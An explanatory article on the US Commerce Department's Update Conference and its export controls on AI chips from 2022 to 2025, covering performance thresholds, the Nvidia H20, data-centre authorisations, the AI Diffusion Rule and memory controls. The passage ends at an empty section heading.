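# The BIS Update Conference and US Export Controls on AI Chips, 2023–2025

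## What the conference is and which chip rules it had to explain

The Update Conference on Export Controls and Policy is a meeting in Washington where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, explains its rules to the companies that must follow them. BIS writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern exports of "dual-use" items, meaning goods, software and technology with both commercial and military uses. Since October 2022, the EAR have restricted China's access to the processors that train and run advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The conferences of March 2024 and March 2025 were the first at which BIS met its full audience of exporters with the chip controls in force.

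BIS's main power is to decide which exports need a licence. Some need one because of the item's technical characteristics, which BIS sets out in its Commerce Control List, and others because of the buyer. The Entity List names foreign parties whose activities run against US security or foreign policy interests (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Export Controls and China*, 2025), and BIS usually refuses licences to supply them. The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods made abroad with certain US technology, software or equipment. This rule is very important for AI chips because Nvidia, the American company that designs many of the best ones, has them manufactured in Taiwan. A Validated End-User (VEU) is a vetted foreign recipient that may receive specified items without a separate licence for each shipment.

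When an export needs a licence, BIS judges the application under a published licence review policy. An exporter can expect BIS to grant the licence under a "presumption of approval" and to refuse it under a "presumption of denial", although the Congressional Research Service notes that BIS can still approve individual cases under the latter.

### Who attends and who speaks

In a letter postponing the 2020 meeting because of COVID-19, Cordell Hull, then the acting head of BIS, called the conference "the premier forum" for businesses to deal with export control policymakers. The audience is largely exporters, their lawyers and compliance staff, and officials from allied governments. Registration cost $1,750 per person in 2025. More than 1,100 people registered for the March 2024 conference, and the trade newsletter WTTL (2024) reported that breakout sessions spilled into overflow rooms with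 video feeds.

At the conference, leaders discuss policy priorities and staff explain the existing rules. BIS's *Preliminary Agenda* for 2025 opened with a two-hour plenary on threats and the administration's priorities, and the next morning's plenary dealt with controls that several countries apply together. The panellists that year included officials from Japan, South Korea and the European Commission. Breakout sessions filled most of the remaining time, and the last morning went to round tables. In the breakouts, specialists explain to exporters how to classify a chip, what a licence application should contain and which features of an order should raise suspicion. The staff presentations that BIS's *Update Conference on Export Controls and Policy* page lists for 2025 include one on semiconductor controls, a China workshop and another on preventing diversion, the rerouting of controlled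 items to forbidden users or countries. Leaders' speeches contain little of this detail, but they are useful to the audience for their hints about the next rule or the next kind of company to be prosecuted.

The two kinds of session also leave different records. BIS's *Registration Information for Attendees* for March 2024 said that the event was in person only and that nobody would record the sessions. Staff's answers to questions that year survive, if at all, in attendees' notes.

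BIS sometimes announces new policy at the conference. At the 2022 meeting, Matthew Axelrod, then the assistant secretary in charge of enforcement, announced a set of changes, which JD Supra's *BIS 2022 Annual Update Conference* summarised for companies. BIS would seek heavier penalties in serious cases, stop accepting settlements in which a company neither admitted nor denied the conduct, and aim to resolve minor self-reported violations within 60 days. Axelrod could make these changes in a speech because they concerned how BIS uses discretion it already has, whereas a new licence requirement for a class of chips takes more than an announcement.

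### The dates, and the missing year

The 35th conference ran from 29 June to 1 July 2022. Russia's invasion of Ukraine dominated it, though speakers also described China's efforts to develop its own semiconductors. The first big chip controls followed fourteen weeks later.

In September 2023 BIS announced that the 36th conference would take place on 28–30 November (*Update Conference on Export Controls and Policy*, 2023). On 7 November (Miller, *BIS Announces New Dates for Export Control Conference*, 2023), three weeks before the opening, BIS moved it to 27–29 March 2024, which left 2023 without an Update Conference. BIS gave no reason in its notice. The planned agenda already had two semiconductor sessions, one on chipmaking tools and one on advanced computing, along with a briefing on China. The 37th conference took place on 18–20 March 2025, under a new administration.

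BIS had released a major revision of its chip controls on 17 October 2023 and held a public briefing on it on 6 November, the day before it postponed the conference. Most of the provisions took effect on 17 November, so the delay meant that exporters had been working under the revised rules for more than four months when they gathered in March.

### What a speech can and cannot do

An official's speech does not change which exports need a licence. If an under secretary describes a lawful kind of sale as a danger, that sale is still lawful after the speech.

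Guidance is a step closer to law. It includes published answers to common questions, briefings, and "red flags", the warning signs that should make a seller look harder at a customer. BIS uses guidance to tell exporters how it reads existing rules. Guidance can affect what a company should have noticed, and so what BIS may later accuse the company of knowing, but it does not put new items under control.

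BIS publishes rules in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and they come in several forms. A proposed rule is a draft for public comment and has no legal force. An interim final rule has legal force from its effective date, but BIS also invites comments and may then amend the text. A final rule also has legal force. BIS does not invite comments on it but can still change it later by issuing another rule. The October 2023 package contained two interim final rules, on chips and on chipmaking tools, and one final rule, which put 13 Chinese entities on the Entity List by Baker McKenzie's count. BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter.

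BIS seldom publishes a proposed rule before it issues rules on China and chips. Companies have complained about this, and BIS responded at length in its October 2023 chip rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). One commenter wanted BIS to return to consulting industry before publishing rules. BIS replied that most of its rules had long taken effect without a proposed version, and that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows this. Others asked for longer delays before rules take effect. BIS answered that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile the equipment the rule was meant to deny them.

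Exporters therefore get little formal warning, so they look for informal hints. BIS has come close to endorsing this. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then National Security Adviser, said that the United States could no longer be content to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies. Three weeks later BIS released the first chip controls. When a commenter cited those remarks, BIS called them "an example of the Administration previewing policy and related controls". Smaller events can also provide hints. On 28 September 2023 Liz Abraham, a BIS adviser, told a defence industry conference in London that the agency hoped to publish its updated chip controls in October, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Official Says Updated Chip Controls Coming in October* (2023). BIS released them nineteen days later.

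Knowing the general direction of a new rule or the month it is likely to appear helps a company decide whether to sign a contract, but is of little use to an engineer who has to check a chip against a threshold. Officials have a good reason to give no more detail than this, since Chinese buyers are listening too. The Congressional Research Service observes that BIS's slow process may itself signal that controls are coming, which gives Chinese firms a chance to stockpile chips and tools.

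### The controls of October 2022 and October 2023

The rule of 7 October 2022 covered advanced computing chips, the computers that contain them, and the equipment for making advanced chips. BIS justified it by citing China's use of supercomputers and AI in weapons design, military planning and surveillance.

Under the 2022 test, a chip was controlled if it exceeded a limit on processing performance and also exchanged data with other chips above a certain speed. Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both conditions. According to the Congressional Research Service, Nvidia then made the A800 and H800 for China, cutting the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. By October 2023, BIS had concluded that chips outside the original control could train AI models nearly as well as the controlled chips.

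The 2023 rule replaced link speed in the test with performance density, meaning performance per unit of chip area. Without the density measure, a buyer could have matched a controlled chip by combining a larger number of small ones. In the rule's preamble, BIS told one commenter that it was keeping the transfer-rate parameter, but the binding operative text for these chips contains no such parameter.

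BIS had found reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China. It also extended the licence requirement for the most powerful chips, which had covered China and Macau, to many other countries from which chips might be diverted, but exempted close partners. BIS would presume approval of applications for most of the added countries. It would presume denial for China, Macau and other countries in the same restricted group, and for companies headquartered in any of them. For some less powerful chips, BIS created an exception under which a seller notifies the agency and waits up to 25 days for an objection. BIS shared the concern about access to chips through cloud services, but left the issue unresolved and asked for comments. The companion rule, BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), covered chipmaking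 tools.

### The performance formula, worked for two chips

The central number in the 2023 rule is total processing performance, or TPP. The rule defines it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, for multiply-accumulate operations: multiply two numbers and add a third, the basic step of a neural network's arithmetic. Manufacturers count each such step as two operations, hence the 2. For a typical AI chip the formula therefore reduces to the advertised trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers.

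The rule uses a chip's "dense" speed, measured without skipping over zeros in the data. Many chips can skip them, and their makers often advertise the faster "sparse" speed that results. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

Nvidia lists the most powerful version of the H100 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. According to a footnote in its datasheet, this is a sparse figure, and the dense figure is half as high, or 1,979. Multiplying the dense figure by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832, about 3.3 times the threshold of 4,800.

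Nvidia announced the H20 for China in November 2023, after BIS had restricted the A800 and H800. Tom's Hardware's *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around US export bans* gives the chip's 8-bit figure as 296, and 296 × 8 = 2,368. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores* gives a 16-bit figure of 148, which yields the same result when multiplied by 16. These look like dense figures, because TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) puts the H100 at 6.68 times the speed of the H20, almost exactly the H100's dense 8-bit figure of 1,979 divided by 296.

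The H20 has a TPP of 2,368, less than half the 4,800 that triggers control by itself. That threshold is one of four tests, and the other three also use density, which is TPP divided by the relevant chip area in square millimetres. TweakTown gives a density of 19.4 for the H100 and 2.9 for the H20.

| Test in the October 2023 rule | H100 (TPP 15,832, density 19.4) | H20 (TPP 2,368, density 2.9) |
|---|---|---|
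| TPP of 4,800 or more | Caught | Clear |
| TPP of 1,600 or more, density of 5.92 or more | Caught | Clear, on density |
| TPP from 2,400 to under 4,800, density from 1.6 to under 5.92 | Above the range | Clear, by 32 points of TPP |
| TPP of 1,600 or more, density from 3.2 to under 5.92 | Above the range | Clear, by 0.3 of density |

These margins are thin because Nvidia cut down its H100 design until it met the thresholds. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, describes the resulting chip, the H20, as designed specifically to comply with them. It puts the H100 at almost ten times the permitted level, while the calculation above gives 3.3 times. Both figures can be right, because the limit that applies to a chip as dense as the H100 is 1,600, and the H100's 15,832 is 9.9 times that.

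TPP also leaves out memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch data from its memory. Training a large model depends mostly on processing power, but inference, which means running a trained model, usually depends more on bandwidth. The cut-down H20 has more bandwidth than the H100, at 4.0 terabytes per second against 3.35. IFP's *The H20 Problem* estimates that the H20 is about 20 percent faster than the H100 at inference. The think tank was arguing for a ban on the H20 when it published that estimate, but the chip's higher bandwidth also suggests an advantage at inference.

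A fixed threshold also becomes less effective over time. Ordinary chips improve until they exceed a limit meant for exceptional ones. BIS anticipated this in 2023 by exempting chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres, if their TPP is under 4,800. Chip designers also learn where the limit is, and AI developers find new uses for chips that fall below it. BIS wrote in the 2023 rule that it would keep its technical parameters under review. The H20 stayed outside the licence requirement until 2025, when BIS told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the chip in China.

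## March 2024: what Estevez and his deputies said, and the rules that followed

Exporters had known about Nvidia's H20 for four months when they gathered in Washington on 27 March 2024, but BIS's three leaders did not mention it in their speeches. Alan Estevez, the under secretary who then ran the agency, gave the keynote. Two assistant secretaries followed: Thea Kendler, whose staff wrote the rules and judged licence applications, and Matthew Axelrod, whose agents enforced the rules. BIS dated the posted texts of all three speeches 28 March, but Estevez spoke on the 27th, according to Export Compliance Daily's *‘Traditional’ Export Due Diligence Isn't Enough, BIS Leader Says*.

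### Estevez's case for slowing China down

Under Secretary Estevez told exporters in his *Keynote Remarks* (2024) that "no magic single control" would stop an adversary forever. Controls impede access and raise costs, and BIS then has to counter attempts to evade them. *BIS Export Control Update Conference Highlights U.S. Priorities* (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2024), a note to clients by three lawyers, recorded the same message from other officials, who called "freezing" Chinese capability unrealistic. Success at this modest aim is hard to check. Estevez said that reports of constraints on China's high-performance computing suggested the controls were having an impact, but he did not name the reports or give a figure.

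Estevez also argued that country-wide limits based on technical capability are "more durable and effective" than lists of companies and case-by-case licensing. A listed company can buy through a new firm with a different name, while a performance threshold applies to every buyer in the country. But a seller can redesign a product to fall below a threshold, as Nvidia had just done. Estevez did not discuss that weakness directly, though he said BIS intended to revisit the chip rules regularly. BIS still used lists too. The Entity List held more than 800 Chinese parties, over 300 of them added under President Biden, and Estevez described these listings as a backstop to the technical controls.

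Estevez conceded, as chip companies had argued since 2022, that when the United States acts alone, its controls are less effective and its companies compete on unequal terms, which can erode the technological lead the controls are meant to protect. He argued that the United States often has to move first and bring others along. Japan and the Netherlands had by then adopted some similar measures.

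At a press conference the same day, Estevez said the United States was now asking allies to stop their companies from servicing certain chipmaking tools in China under contracts that predated the latest US controls, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Pushing Allies to Stop Servicing Advanced Chip Tools in China* (2024). He thought key components were worth restricting, but not routine maintenance that Chinese firms could do themselves. The obvious target was ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines. Estevez predicted that the effort would succeed but acknowledged that officials were still working out what other governments' laws allowed. Fortune's *U.S. widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024) reported on 5 April that he would join a delegation to the Netherlands the following week.

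Estevez listed the questions that BIS asks before it imposes a control:

- What national security or foreign policy concern would it address?
- Would it achieve its objective?
- How would it affect US technological leadership?
- Would it have other side effects?
- Would allies act too?
- Could BIS enforce it?

Estevez did not say how BIS weighs the answers, so an exporter could not use the list to predict a rule. A "no" on the question about allies evidently did not prevent BIS from acting, since it had issued the October 2022 controls before Japan and the Netherlands joined.

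The figures Estevez gave near the end of the speech make enforcement look difficult. After inflation, BIS's budget for its core export control work had stayed roughly flat since 2010, while total US exports had grown by about 62 percent. Exports that need a BIS licence had grown by about 126 percent since 2014. Licence applications had doubled, from about 20,000 in 2012 to more than 40,000 a year, and staff handled them on a computer system from 2006. BIS had 150 enforcement agents for more than 30 million export transactions a year, or one agent for every 200,000. Estevez was arguing for more money, with congressional staff in the room, but the figures help to explain why BIS relied so heavily on companies to check their own customers.

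### Kendler's more specific signals

Kendler's speech on 28 March was more useful for predicting the next rule. According to *Remarks as Prepared for Delivery* (2024), BIS would "shortly" publish proposed rules on exports to foreign militaries, intelligence organisations and security services, using powers Congress had granted in a defence bill. Three weeks later, the law firm Alston & Bird told clients in *Regulatory Recap* (2024) to expect rules on military and intelligence entities.

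Kendler also said that BIS would soon publish controls that it had worked out with allies separately from the Wassenaar Arrangement. The Arrangement's 42 member states maintain common lists of weapons and dual-use goods, which each member controls under its own laws. They add items by consensus, and Kendler said that Russia, a member, had blocked new controls for two years. The United States and its partners had therefore decided to adopt some of the stalled proposals under their own laws, without a formal decision by the whole group. Officials call such controls "plurilateral".

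The third signal was vaguer. Kendler gave the example of a Validated End-User (VEU) in India and pointed out that the status, unlike a licence, has no expiry date. BIS was looking at how it might use VEU status more widely around the world. Kendler invited comments but did not mention data centres. The idea was part of what Kendler called a "trusted tech ecosystem", in which countries willing to use American technology responsibly would get it more easily.

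### Axelrod on enforcement

Axelrod announced tougher settlement terms at the 2022 conference. His *Remarks as Prepared for Delivery* (2024) cited a penalty that was already a year old as their best-known case. This was the $300 million penalty against Seagate, an American hard drive maker, which the remarks described as the largest standalone administrative penalty in BIS's history. BIS alleged that Seagate had shipped millions of drives to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, without a licence. Estevez had said that Seagate kept selling after its only two competitors stopped.

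The Seagate case did not involve AI chips, but it was based on a foreign direct product rule, the type of rule that also brings Nvidia's Taiwanese-made processors under US control. A chip designer could learn from the case that manufacturing abroad would not exempt its products from US controls, and that BIS would notice if its rivals had stopped selling because of the same rule.

Axelrod made four new announcements:

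- updated guidance for freight forwarders, the firms that arrange shipments
- a new edition of *Don't Let This Happen to You*, BIS's collection of past cases
- a list of parties that had asked companies to join foreign boycotts, mainly relevant to the Arab League's boycott of Israel
- letters to more than 20 American companies naming over 600 foreign parties that had sold dual-use goods to Russia, with a request to stop supplying them voluntarily

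None of these concerned AI chips. Most of the speech and its statistics were about Russia. Estevez reported that BIS had detained 559 shipments bound for Russia, worth more than $284 million, between February 2022 and the end of 2023. Neither man gave a comparable figure for chips bound for China. The AI case they both cited was the indictment of a Chinese national for allegedly stealing files containing trade secrets, rather than processors, from Google.

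Some of the enforcement message applied to chip sellers. Axelrod reminded companies that deliberately hiding a significant possible violation would now count against them, and that BIS would give credit to firms that reported their competitors. Disclosures of potentially serious violations had risen by nearly 80 percent in a year. Axelrod attributed the rise to the new policy, although the Russia and chip controls of 2022 had also added many rules that companies could violate. Mortlock and colleagues noted that, according to another official, more than 24 percent of over 1,500 checks on foreign buyers had unfavorable results. Officials told exporters to be wary of office-park addresses shared by hundreds of companies.

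### What BIS issued, and how soon

| Signal in March 2024 | How plain it was | What BIS issued | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estevez: BIS will keep revisiting the chip rules | General promise | Corrections to the October 2023 rules, released 29 March 2024 | 2 days |
| Kendler: proposed rules on militaries, intelligence bodies and security services | Announced | Two proposed rules, published 29 July 2024 | 4 months |
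| Kendler: new controls agreed with allies | Announced, without naming the items | Controls on quantum computing, chipmaking and 3D printing, issued 5 September 2024 | Just over 5 months |
| Estevez: reporting requirements for large AI models | Announced | Proposed rule, published 11 September 2024 | 5½ months |
| Kendler: wider use of VEU status | Hinted | VEU programme for data centres, announced 30 September 2024 | 6 months |
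| Kendler: easier access for trusted partners | Hinted, but only in part | AI Diffusion Rule, announced 13 January 2025 | 9½ months |

The chip corrections came out on the last day of the conference, as Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Releases Rule to Update, Correct Chip Controls* (2024) reported, and took effect on 4 April. They are weak evidence of how well speeches predict rules, because BIS had probably finished the text before Estevez spoke. The docket number begins with 240321, which looks like the date 21 March 2024, six days before the conference opened.

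The draft corrections ran to 186 pages. Some fixed an error from October 2023, when BIS created new entries for products that contain advanced chips and accidentally removed older controls from some of those products. BIS gave the example of a type of computer that needed a licence for every country except Canada. If the computer contained an advanced AI chip, an exporter could send it to many of those countries without a licence. BIS restored the lost controls. It also clarified that the October 2023 requirement to notify BIS before certain exports applied to computers as well as loose chips.

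Another change affected parts for Chinese-made chipmaking tools. BIS's *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules to Restrict the PRC’s Access* (2024) explained that the first export of such a part needs a licence if the part will eventually go into one of those tools, even if a company in another country builds it into something else beforehand. Alston & Bird complained that BIS had given companies no meaningful guidance on how to screen for uses several steps removed from the sale.

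The September controls fit Kendler's description closely. BIS required a licence for every destination but created License Exception IEC for countries that had adopted equivalent controls. Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Implements Export Controls on Semiconductor, Additive Manufacturing, and Quantum Computing Items* (2024) called the result a new plurilateral regime. Russia had no vote in it. ArentFox Schiff's *Qualms About Quantum* described the first eligible countries as close Western European allies plus Australia and Japan. Eligibility varied by item, so a country might qualify for quantum computers but not for a particular chipmaking tool. BIS would presume denial for China and Russia, according to EMSNow's *BIS Imposes New Export Controls on Quantum, Semiconductor and Additive Manufacturing Technologies*.

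The chip-related items included technology for gate-all-around transistors, a design for the most advanced chips in which the gate, the part that switches the current, surrounds the channel on all sides. Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Controls on Additive Manufacturing, Quantum Computing* explained that BIS also wrote a general licence for work that companies in allied countries had already begun on these transistors.

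The two announcements that led only to proposed rules had less effect. In July BIS proposed to widen its licence requirements for military users and to extend them to more intelligence bodies and to foreign security services. It had not finalised those rules when the Biden administration left office. Estevez had said in March that BIS "is proposing" reporting requirements for large AI models, under an executive order from October 2023, but BIS did not formally propose them until September. The proposal would have required US developers to report every quarter on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule.

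### How the data-centre VEU worked

Until autumn 2024 the VEU programme covered only China and India. BIS's final rule in the Federal Register (2024) added a second kind of status, for data centres. This status was open to operators in any country where advanced AI chips needed a licence, except countries under a US arms embargo, such as China.

An operator, or a supplier on its behalf, first had to send BIS a detailed application. It had to list current and potential customers, disclose any dealings with parties on US restricted lists, and describe the site's physical security, its cybersecurity, its staff's access to the machines and the computing power that each intended use required. BIS wrote in the rule that the applicant's national government would need to give the United States assurances about safe and secure use. BIS's press release, *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program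 for Eligible Data Centers* (2024), said only that the programme "may include" such assurances.

A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments then judged the application. If the committee approved it, BIS sent a letter naming the permitted items and the conditions, which could include inspections by US officials and a cap on the computing power given to countries of concern. Suppliers could then ship without individual licences. The operator could move chips between its own approved sites but could not pass them to anyone else without further permission. It had to report twice a year on its stock of chips, how it was using them and who its customers were.

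These reports let BIS see who rents the machines after delivery, which an ordinary chip sale does not reveal. The scheme was small at first, and BIS estimated in the Federal Register that it would bring ten applications. An operator that was refused faced no new restrictions and could still apply for ordinary licences.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

A week before President Biden left office, BIS made this voluntary scheme part of a worldwide system under the AI Diffusion Rule. The October 2023 rule had required licences to export the most powerful chips to a limited set of countries. The new rule required them for every destination, with exceptions that in effect sorted the world into three tiers.

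The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 allies and partners. Cleary Gottlieb's list of them includes Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and Germany, but not Poland or Switzerland. Top-tier countries could receive chips without a licence under an exception. BIS kept its presumption of denial for the bottom tier, which consisted of the arms-embargoed countries and Macau. The middle tier contained the remaining countries, about 150 according to Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership*.

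For a middle-tier country, BIS would presume approval of ordinary licence applications until the country reached a cap, then refuse them. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) put the cap at the equivalent of 50,000 advanced chips per country. BIS measured the cap in total processing performance (TPP), the measure from its 2023 rule. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 50,000 of them come to about 790 million. Small orders did not count towards the cap.

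Anyone who wanted to build on a larger scale needed VEU status, which BIS now split in two:

- **Universal VEU.** A company based in a top-tier country could obtain one authorisation to build data centres anywhere outside the bottom tier. It had to keep at least 75 percent of its controlled chips in the top tier and could put no more than 7 percent in any single country outside it. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States.
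- **National VEU.** A company based anywhere outside the bottom tier could apply to build in a specified country. The White House gave the limit as 320,000 advanced chips over two years.

An American cloud company with a million controlled chips, for example, would have had to keep 750,000 of them in top-tier countries, including 500,000 in the United States. It could have placed the other 250,000 in middle-tier countries, but no more than 70,000 in any one country, so it would have needed at least four countries to use its full allowance.

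BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explained that chips sent to either kind of VEU did not count towards the host country's cap. A single national VEU could therefore hold more than six times as many chips as all the country's ordinary licence-holders combined. The Diffusion Rule changed VEU status from a way to avoid paperwork, as it had been in September 2024, into the main route to a large data centre in most of the world. Companies had to accept American security conditions to get it.

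BIS also controlled the weights of some AI models for the first time. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its output. The rule required a licence to export the weights of models trained with 10^26 operations or more, according to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). Companies based in top-tier countries could still deploy their own models in most countries without a licence. BIS exempted published weights and any closed model less powerful than the best open one.

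The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged the security requirements for universal VEUs relatively straightforward. Brookings called the limits on the middle tier "byzantine" and warned that they would make computing power scarce around the world. BIS argued that training of the most advanced models should stay in the United States and allied countries, and that China could obtain chips through countries with weaker oversight. The caps were never tested because exporters did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, and BIS said shortly before that date that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* noted.

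A careful listener in March 2024 could have guessed that VEU status would spread to new countries. But the three speakers gave no hint of national caps, export licences for model weights or licence requirements for countries that had never needed them. Kendler had in one respect suggested the opposite, by talking about making advanced technology "readily accessible" to willing partners, many of which would have faced a limit for the first time under the new rules. The speakers also didn't hint at BIS's December 2024 controls on high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that AI chips depend on) or the foundry due diligence rule that followed in January.

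## March 2025: Lutnick, Kessler and the staff sessions

The next conference opened on 18 March 2025, five days after the Senate confirmed Jeffrey Kessler, a Washington trade lawyer, as BIS under secretary. The vote was 54 to 45, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Kessler Confirmed to Lead BIS* (2025). BIS's preliminary agenda did not name Kessler or Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, and it listed stand-ins for both assistant secretaries. But Lutnick gave the keynote, and GRIP's *Lutnick promises tougher export-control regime as BIS offers compliance tips* put the audience at about 1,000. Some of the exporters there had been waiting six weeks for BIS to process their licence applications.

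### The licensing pause

Buchanan's *Department of Commerce Pauses Processing of All New Export License Applications* (2025), a law firm's notice to clients, reported that BIS had told its licensing officers to "hold without action" all new applications filed after 5 February. BIS never announced this. The Semiconductor Industry Association told its members there was no formal hold. It said that James Rockas, then the acting under secretary, had asked to review licences, and that officers with legal deadlines had set some applications aside in the meantime. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions, Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025) quoted that message, along with lawyers who said BIS staff had told their clients that a freeze was in place.

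The White House replaced Rockas in late February, and BIS began processing some license applications again. Export Compliance Daily's *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses* (2025) reported that lawyers believed the agency was still holding sensitive applications, such as those involving advanced technology for China. At least three senior career officials had left or were about to leave. One was Matt Borman, who had led the writing of the Russia controls in 2022. A former colleague called him "indispensable".

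Neither Lutnick nor Kessler mentioned the pause at the conference, according to Buchanan's *Secretary Lutnick Addresses Industry at BIS Update Conference* (2025). Other officials did, and lawyers from Foley Hoag wrote on Mondaq (2025) that BIS expected to relax it and start issuing decisions in the coming weeks. Exporters had gone to Washington for this kind of practical forecast, but it held for about a week. Four people with knowledge of the matter told Export Compliance Daily that BIS reinstated the pause days after the conference. Licensing did not recover quickly. Timura and Toussaint's *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (2026) described processing times as the longest in more than 30 years.

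### Lutnick's speech

Lutnick promised "a dramatic increase in enforcement and fines for people who break the rules". The fullest account of the speech, Export Compliance Daily's *Expect 'Dramatic Increase' in Export Penalties, Commerce Secretary Says*, includes no target, timetable or new legal power. Kaniecki, Kavanaugh and Johnson (2025), in *U.S. Government Signals Intent to Increase Enforcement of U.S. Export Controls*, gave the maximum civil penalty at the time as the greater of $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction. BIS could therefore already seek $100 million for an illegal $50 million sale of AI servers. It could raise fines substantially without new legal power by choosing larger cases and giving smaller discounts in settlements, although the earlier $300 million Seagate penalty would be hard to exceed.

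Lutnick's main example of the problem was DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose models had recently drawn worldwide attention. He asked whether anyone in the room believed "the nonsense that DeepSeek was built without our chips", and said people had redirected American chips to China for money. Reuters' *Commerce chief seeks industry help to prevent China from getting US chips* noted that he was repeating an earlier claim. Neither news report mentions him naming a seller, shipment or quantity, or offering any other evidence.

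The question also combined two claims, that DeepSeek used American chips and that it got them illegally. The first was not in dispute. DeepSeek had said in its December 2024 technical report that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until BIS tightened the rules in October 2023. Nvidia said in January 2025 that DeepSeek's work showed how developers could create new models with computing power that fully complied with export controls. DeepSeek could still have bought other chips illegally, but Lutnick needed evidence of an illegal purchase, which the success of DeepSeek's models did not provide.

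He asked companies to help as "eyes and ears for BIS", according to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Update Conference Takeaways* (2025). Matthew Axelrod, who had given the enforcement speech a year earlier and was now in private practice, co-wrote the note. The request continued Axelrod's policy of giving credit to firms that reported their competitors.

Lutnick's trade proposal had the least precedent in the 2024 speeches. He said the administration would try to include export controls in its trade deals, so that other countries would have to choose between alignment with the United States and "selling your soul" for cheaper goods. Estevez had treated allied controls as a matter for security talks, in which Washington moved first and persuaded others to follow. Tying controls to tariffs and market access gives the United States more leverage over a reluctant government, but it also makes the controls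 negotiable, so the other side can ask for concessions too. Lutnick spoke only of other countries tightening their rules.

Buchanan's lawyers reported that Kessler opened the session with Lutnick that morning, but no text or press account of Kessler's remarks appears to have been published. BIS had again told attendees that it would not record any session.

### The rules that staff were teaching

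Unlike the speeches, the staff sessions covered the rules inherited from the Biden administration. BIS's *Updates on Semiconductor Controls*, the slides for the main session on chips, lists four rules, which BIS had published between April 2024 and 16 January 2025. The first two were the chip corrections and the controls agreed with allies. The other two, a large package from December 2024 and the foundry due diligence rule, were interim final rules. Their comment periods had closed on 14 March, the day after the Senate confirmed Kessler, and the new leaders had not said whether they would keep either one.

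The list omits the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had issued in the same week as the foundry rule. Staff may have covered it in another session, or they may have seen little point in teaching it because Export Compliance Daily had reported two weeks earlier that the administration was expected to revise the rule.

**High-bandwidth memory.** The December 2024 rule restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which the chip thresholds of 2022 and 2023 had not covered. HBM consists of stacked memory dies joined by thousands of vertical connections through the silicon. It sits beside the processor and feeds it data very quickly. BIS's *China Workshop*, another set of staff slides, called it critical to both training and inference at scale. A Chinese company that designs its own AI processor needs HBM, and the rule made foreign HBM hard to buy. The rule did not add bandwidth to the test for finished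 processors, so Nvidia could keep selling the H20.

BIS also wanted to stop Chinese factories from making HBM themselves. It did this by redefining "advanced" memory, because the EAR restrict what anyone may supply to a factory that produces it. The 2022 definition used a measure of the chip's smallest features, 18 nanometres or less. In December BIS switched to the size of a memory cell and the amount of memory per square millimetre, then tightened both figures six weeks later in the foundry rule:

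| Memory counts as advanced if | December 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Area of one memory cell is below | 0.0019 square micrometres | 0.0026 square micrometres |
| Density is above | 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre | 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre |
| Vertical connections per die exceed | No test | 3,000 |

A chip that meets any one of the tests is advanced. The slides suggest that under the December figures, a factory could still have made dies for HBM3, a generation BIS did not want China to have, without being treated as advanced. The January figures lowered the threshold to HBM2, an older generation. BIS then needed a way to tell a factory making HBM2 from one making ordinary memory of similar density, so it counted the vertical connections.

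The same rule put new controls on 24 types of chipmaking tool and three types of software, and added two foreign direct product rules to cover tools made abroad. One applies to certain tools if the seller knows that they are going to China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The other covers a longer list of tools and is aimed at particular factories, which BIS marks with a "footnote 5" on the Entity List. There is no minimum American content for tools going to those factories, so a single American chip can be enough to bring a foreign-made tool under US rules.

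BIS exempted 33 countries, including Japan, the Netherlands and Germany, but not Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore or Israel. A Dutch company can ship a tool from the Netherlands to a footnote 5 factory without a US licence, though it still has to obey Dutch law. A Taiwanese company shipping the same tool from Singapore needs a US licence.

Staff also went through eight new red flags. One concerns a factory building physically connected to another where advanced chips are made. The seller must treat the two as one advanced factory unless BIS says otherwise in a formal advisory opinion.

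### How the foundry due diligence rule works

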